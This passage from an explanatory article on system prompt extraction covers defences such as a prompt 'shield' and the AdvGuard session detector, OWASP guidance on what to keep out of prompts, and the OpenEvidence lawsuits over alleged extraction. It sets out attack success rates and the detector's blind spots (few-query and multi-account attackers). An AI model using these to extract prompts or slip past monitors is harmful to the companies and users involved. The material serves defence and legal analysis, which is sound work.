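where ⊕ joins the two texts, L measures leakage and U measures how well the product still does its normal job. The threshold τ is the lowest acceptable value of U, for example 0.9, where 1 means that the shield makes no difference. The system calculates leakage from the answers to 50 attack queries:

L = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β r_a)

Here r_a is the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the answer to query a, and β is 10. The exponential gives the worst leaks the most weight, so a shield can't get a good score if it stops 49 attacks but fails badly on the last.

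In the Raccoon test described above, PSM cut the average success rate from 42% to 8% on GPT-5-mini, from 59% to 5% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 27% to 4% on GPT-4o-mini. Unlike the filter, it worked about as well when the queries asked for output in another language.

But a persistent attacker may still succeed even when the average success rate is low. A rate of 8% over 59 queries means that nearly five queries succeed per prompt on average. The average doesn't show whether every prompt leaks to a few queries or a few prompts leak to nearly all of them. Jawad and Brunel also left attacks over long conversations to future work.

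The shield appears to have little effect on normal use. With it, answers were between 99.7% and 114.8% as similar to reference answers from GPT-4o as they were without it. The top figure probably reflects the roughness of the measure more than any improvement from the shield. Finding a shield takes many test queries, but using it adds only a little text to the prompt.

A company can also look for attacks in the incoming queries. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a classifier could flag queries that didn't fit a product's purpose, although they expected attackers with enough resources to get around it. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, extend this idea from single queries to whole sessions. Their system, AdvGuard, works as follows:

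1. A classifier scores each query and blocks obvious attempts at extraction.
2. AdvGuard links each remaining query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rewording the same request creates a large cluster of linked queries.
3. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high total similarity. A second classifier examines the pattern of links, to distinguish an attack from innocent repetition such as editing a document over and over.
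4. If the second classifier detects an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard against two automated attacks that adapt to the answers they receive. Without a defence, these attacks recovered the exact prompt 73% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack and the model. With AdvGuard, they recovered it at most 1% of the time. An earlier defence called PromptKeeper, which replaces suspicious answers, did about as well by this measure, but AdvGuard has the practical advantage of not needing access to the prompt or the answers.

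AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary queries, and a false alarm at the last stage locks an innocent user out for the rest of the session. The system added an average of 33 milliseconds per query, which few users would notice.

An attacker who needs only a few queries could be a bigger problem, because the later stages act only once a cluster contains at least 30 queries. Until then, the first classifier works alone. It caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests, but only 69% in another that mixed them into long conversations. Zhang and colleagues extracted most of the prompts in their development set with five handwritten queries, so an attacker might succeed long before a cluster reaches 30.

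Nayan and colleagues also excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, and all their test queries were in English. They measured leakage only on open models (Falcon3, Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and the much older GPT-2), so it is still unknown how well AdvGuard would protect a current commercial product.

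## Should a system prompt be treated as a secret?

Yiming Zhang and colleagues wrote that "prompts are not secrets", meaning that an ordinary user can often recover them. They didn't argue that recovering another company's prompt is lawful or that companies ought to publish theirs, and the ease of recovering prompts doesn't settle either question.

### What to leave out of a prompt

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, includes system prompt leakage in its list of ten major risks in applications built on language models. In that entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP advises companies not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It thinks the real danger comes from what a company puts in the prompt or relies on the prompt to do, not from the leak itself.

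Suppose a shop's assistant can look up orders in a database. If the shop puts the database password in the system prompt so that the assistant can log in, anyone who extracts the prompt could try the password directly and perhaps read every customer's orders. A safer design keeps the password in ordinary software between the model and the database. The model sends that software an order number, and the software logs in and fetches the order, so the password never enters the text that the model reads.

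The shop also has to stop customers from seeing each other's orders. If it writes that rule only in the prompt, a user may talk the model into an exception. Hiding the prompt wouldn't fix this, because a user can try the same trick without knowing how the rule is worded. Instead, the software can compare the account on the order with the signed-in customer's account and return nothing if they differ. That check gives the same result whatever the user types. Someone who extracts this assistant's prompt will learn that it can look up orders, which any customer already knows.

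One of OWASP's examples is less convincing. It describes a bank's chatbot whose prompt gives a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a total loan limit of $10,000, and warns that attackers who learn these limits could bypass them. But knowing a limit doesn't help anyone exceed it if the bank's payment software enforces it. The leak matters only if only the chatbot enforces the limit, and then a customer could find the limit by asking for larger and larger transfers. OWASP itself notes that attackers can work out many of a product's rules just by using it.

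When agents carry out tasks that need different levels of access, OWASP recommends dividing the tasks among several agents and giving each only the permissions it needs. This limits the damage if an attacker takes control of one.

In August 2024, after reading about output2prompt, which infers prompts from ordinary answers, Willison similarly wrote that it wasn't worth trying to protect system prompts. He compared them to the HTML and JavaScript that a website sends to a visitor's browser. The site's owner can make the code hard to read, but should expect a determined visitor to read it anyway.

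Willison's comparison with web page code is inexact because a browser has to download a page's code to display it, so the visitor always gets a complete copy. A system prompt stays on the company's side, and an attacker gets only what comes out in the model's answers, which may be incomplete or wrong. This difference has little effect on what a company can safely put in a prompt, since one leaked password is enough to cause trouble, but it matters more to a company trying to stop rivals from copying a long prompt. Web code can be under copyright even though anyone can view it, so the comparison doesn't imply that people may reuse any prompt they manage to read.

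### Why a company might still keep its prompt private

A prompt with no passwords in it may still be worth hiding. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, gave a detailed commercial argument for doing so in its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025), which began a lawsuit against a rival, Pathway Medical. It described its prompt as the product of years of investment and experiment, drawing on what the company had learned about its users, market and competitors. A rival who copies the prompt gets the benefit of that work without paying for it. OpenEvidence argued that companies will have less reason to do the work if anyone can copy the result.

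OpenEvidence accepted that companies may test each other's products to see how well they perform. It compared this to a soda maker buying a competitor's bottle and tasting it. It said extracting the prompt was more like sneaking into the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

Even imperfect secrecy can have commercial value. A rival who recovers only the general sense of a prompt may miss the details that took longest to get right, and would have to repeat some of the testing to find them.

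Hiding a prompt can also slow down other attacks. OWASP gives the example of an attacker who extracts a prompt and finds that it forbids offensive content, external links and running code. The attacker then uses prompt injection to get around those instructions and run code on the company's system. Trial and error might have revealed the same restrictions, but extracting the prompt saves the attacker time and leaves fewer suspicious queries for the company to notice.

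How much a rival gains from a prompt depends on what else is in the product. In Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called OpenEvidence's prompts "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model". He thought the company had exaggerated the harm. There is some support for his view in OpenEvidence's own complaint, where the company also credited its success to a constant supply of new medical research and a model trained specifically for medicine, and mentioned a content partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A rival with only the prompt would have none of these.

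### What users gain from seeing it

A user who can read the system prompt can see part of what shapes the answers. Suppose a shopping assistant has instructions to recommend the shop's own brands first. A customer who knows this can treat its recommendations as advertising rather than neutral advice. Instructions to avoid a subject are even harder to spot from outside, because users may not be able to tell that an answer has left something out.

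Some developers already publish their prompts. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) cites Anthropic's public collection, and xAI has published a prompt for Grok 4.1 Fast. Both companies make their own models, so a competitor who copies the prompt still lacks the model it was written for. A company that builds on another firm's model would give away a larger share of its product by publishing its prompt.

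A published prompt may not be the one the model had when it gave a particular answer, since Anthropic also uses versions that it doesn't publish. Even a complete prompt wouldn't show what the model learned in training, which also affects its answers.

Extraction lets outsiders check what a company has published, as with the extra sentence in Claude 3's prompt. A company that relies on secrecy to hide an embarrassing instruction is taking a considerable risk.

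As a compromise, a company could tell users about instructions that affect their interests, such as a preference for its own brands, and keep the exact wording private. Users would have to trust the company's summary, but rivals wouldn't get the tested prompt.

### What would make a prompt a trade secret?

When a rival extracts a company's system prompt, the company may turn to trade-secret law. The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because it isn't generally known and others can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must then show misappropriation, as Pathway's lawyers set out in their motion. This can mean acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that the means were improper.

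OpenEvidence said it had trained its model to resist prompt extraction, encrypted its code, banned extraction in its terms of use and blocked accounts that tried it. It also said that employees signed confidentiality agreements and that only the few who worked on the prompt could see it.

These measures may not have to stop every attack. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Bloomberg Law that a court will at some point decide a developer did enough, even though someone clever got around its defences. But Camilla Hrdy of Rutgers University doubted that a company could release an AI product to the public, forbid reverse engineering in its terms and then call the prompt a trade secret. She said information that is still easy to get shouldn't count as a trade secret.

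Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Will AI Upend IP?*, note that courts usually give much less protection to features users can see than to a product's hidden workings. A system prompt is hard to classify this way because it is hidden, but a user may be able to extract it through the ordinary chat window. High extraction rates in research could help a defendant argue that prompts are readily ascertainable. But those rates came mostly from unguarded test services, so evidence about the particular product would be more relevant.

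Trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by examining it, even when the secret is valuable and well guarded. Grimmelmann described prompt extraction as a common form of reverse engineering. Fabio Marino, an intellectual property lawyer, said that someone with legitimate access who simply asked the right questions could argue that there was no misappropriation. Using stolen credentials would make it easier to show improper means, which is why the way Pathway opened its account became important.

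The answer may also change as extraction becomes more common. Goldman pointed to a 1970 case, *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher*, in which a federal appeals court found that hiring someone to photograph a construction site from the air might be improper. Doing so was expensive then, but now anyone can look at such a site on Google Earth.

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence sued three competitors in 2025, starting with Pathway in a Massachusetts federal court on 26 February. It alleged that Pathway's co-founder had opened an account using the professional identification number of someone in Florida, then sent dozens of queries designed to extract the prompt. It also alleged that Pathway had obtained at least part of the prompt and used it to improve its own product. It made this second claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believed the claim but didn't know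 it first-hand.

In June, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It said the dispute concerned a single 15-minute chat in which OpenEvidence's system had repeatedly answered that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway said it had obtained nothing, and argued that the law doesn't treat a failed attempt as misappropriation. It also objected that OpenEvidence hadn't identified what in the prompt was secret, even in a confidential filing to the judge.

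Pathway explained the account by saying that its co-founder, a licensed doctor in Canada, had no US identification number and had otherwise registered under his real name. It also accused an OpenEvidence engineer of posing as a physician to open a Pathway account.

If OpenEvidence's defences had worked, it could more easily show that it had taken reasonable measures, but it would struggle to show that Pathway had obtained anything.

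OpenEvidence had also invoked a copyright law that bans bypassing digital locks. Pathway replied that sending questions through an ordinary account bypassed nothing. It cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office found that this law didn't stop researchers from using adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The report isn't a court ruling, and it addressed safety research rather than a competitor's conduct.

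The case ended before a court could settle these arguments. OpenEvidence was already suing Doximity, an online network for doctors that offers its own AI tools, when Doximity bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew the Pathway suit on 23 October. OpenEvidence kept the right to refile the claims and planned to pursue its allegations in the Doximity case.

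OpenEvidence filed a second suit in California in June 2025, against Veracity Health, the company behind the product Vera Health. According to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs Vera Health*, a blog post from another company in the same market, OpenEvidence alleged more than 600 attempts to access its platform by impersonating health professionals. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence's lawyers told the court of a settlement on 31 October. The companies didn't publish the terms, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

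The Doximity case, which OpenEvidence filed in Massachusetts on 20 June 2025, lasted longest. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* lists trade-secret, computer-fraud and copyright claims among those in the original suit. OpenEvidence alleged that Doximity's engineers posed as doctors to extract confidential parts of its system. Doximity denied wrongdoing and countersued for false advertising, unfair business practices and defamation.

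On 29 October 2025, OpenEvidence filed a new version of its complaint without the trade-secret claim, according to Doximity's 2026 annual report. Companies drop claims for many reasons, so dropping this one wasn't an admission that the prompt wasn't a trade secret. The new complaint accused Doximity, Pathway and several individuals of computer fraud, breach of contract, unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property).

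On 22 January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns dismissed the trespass claim and Pathway's counterclaims for false advertising and unfair business practices. He allowed OpenEvidence's other claims and all of Doximity's counterclaims to continue. At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a claim if true, so Stearns did not decide whether Doximity had extracted anything. He also had no trade-secret claim left to decide.

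The claims that survived were mostly about how Doximity had allegedly gained access to the product. A company may therefore be able to sue a rival for using false credentials or breaking its terms of use without proving that its prompt is a trade secret. The case never reached trial, so no court tested the limits of this approach. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported the settlement on 20 October. According to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*, the companies were still exchanging evidence when they settled, and they asked the court to dismiss all their claims permanently.

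None of the three lawsuits produced a ruling on whether an extracted system prompt can be a trade secret, or whether asking a chatbot for its prompt is an improper way to get it.
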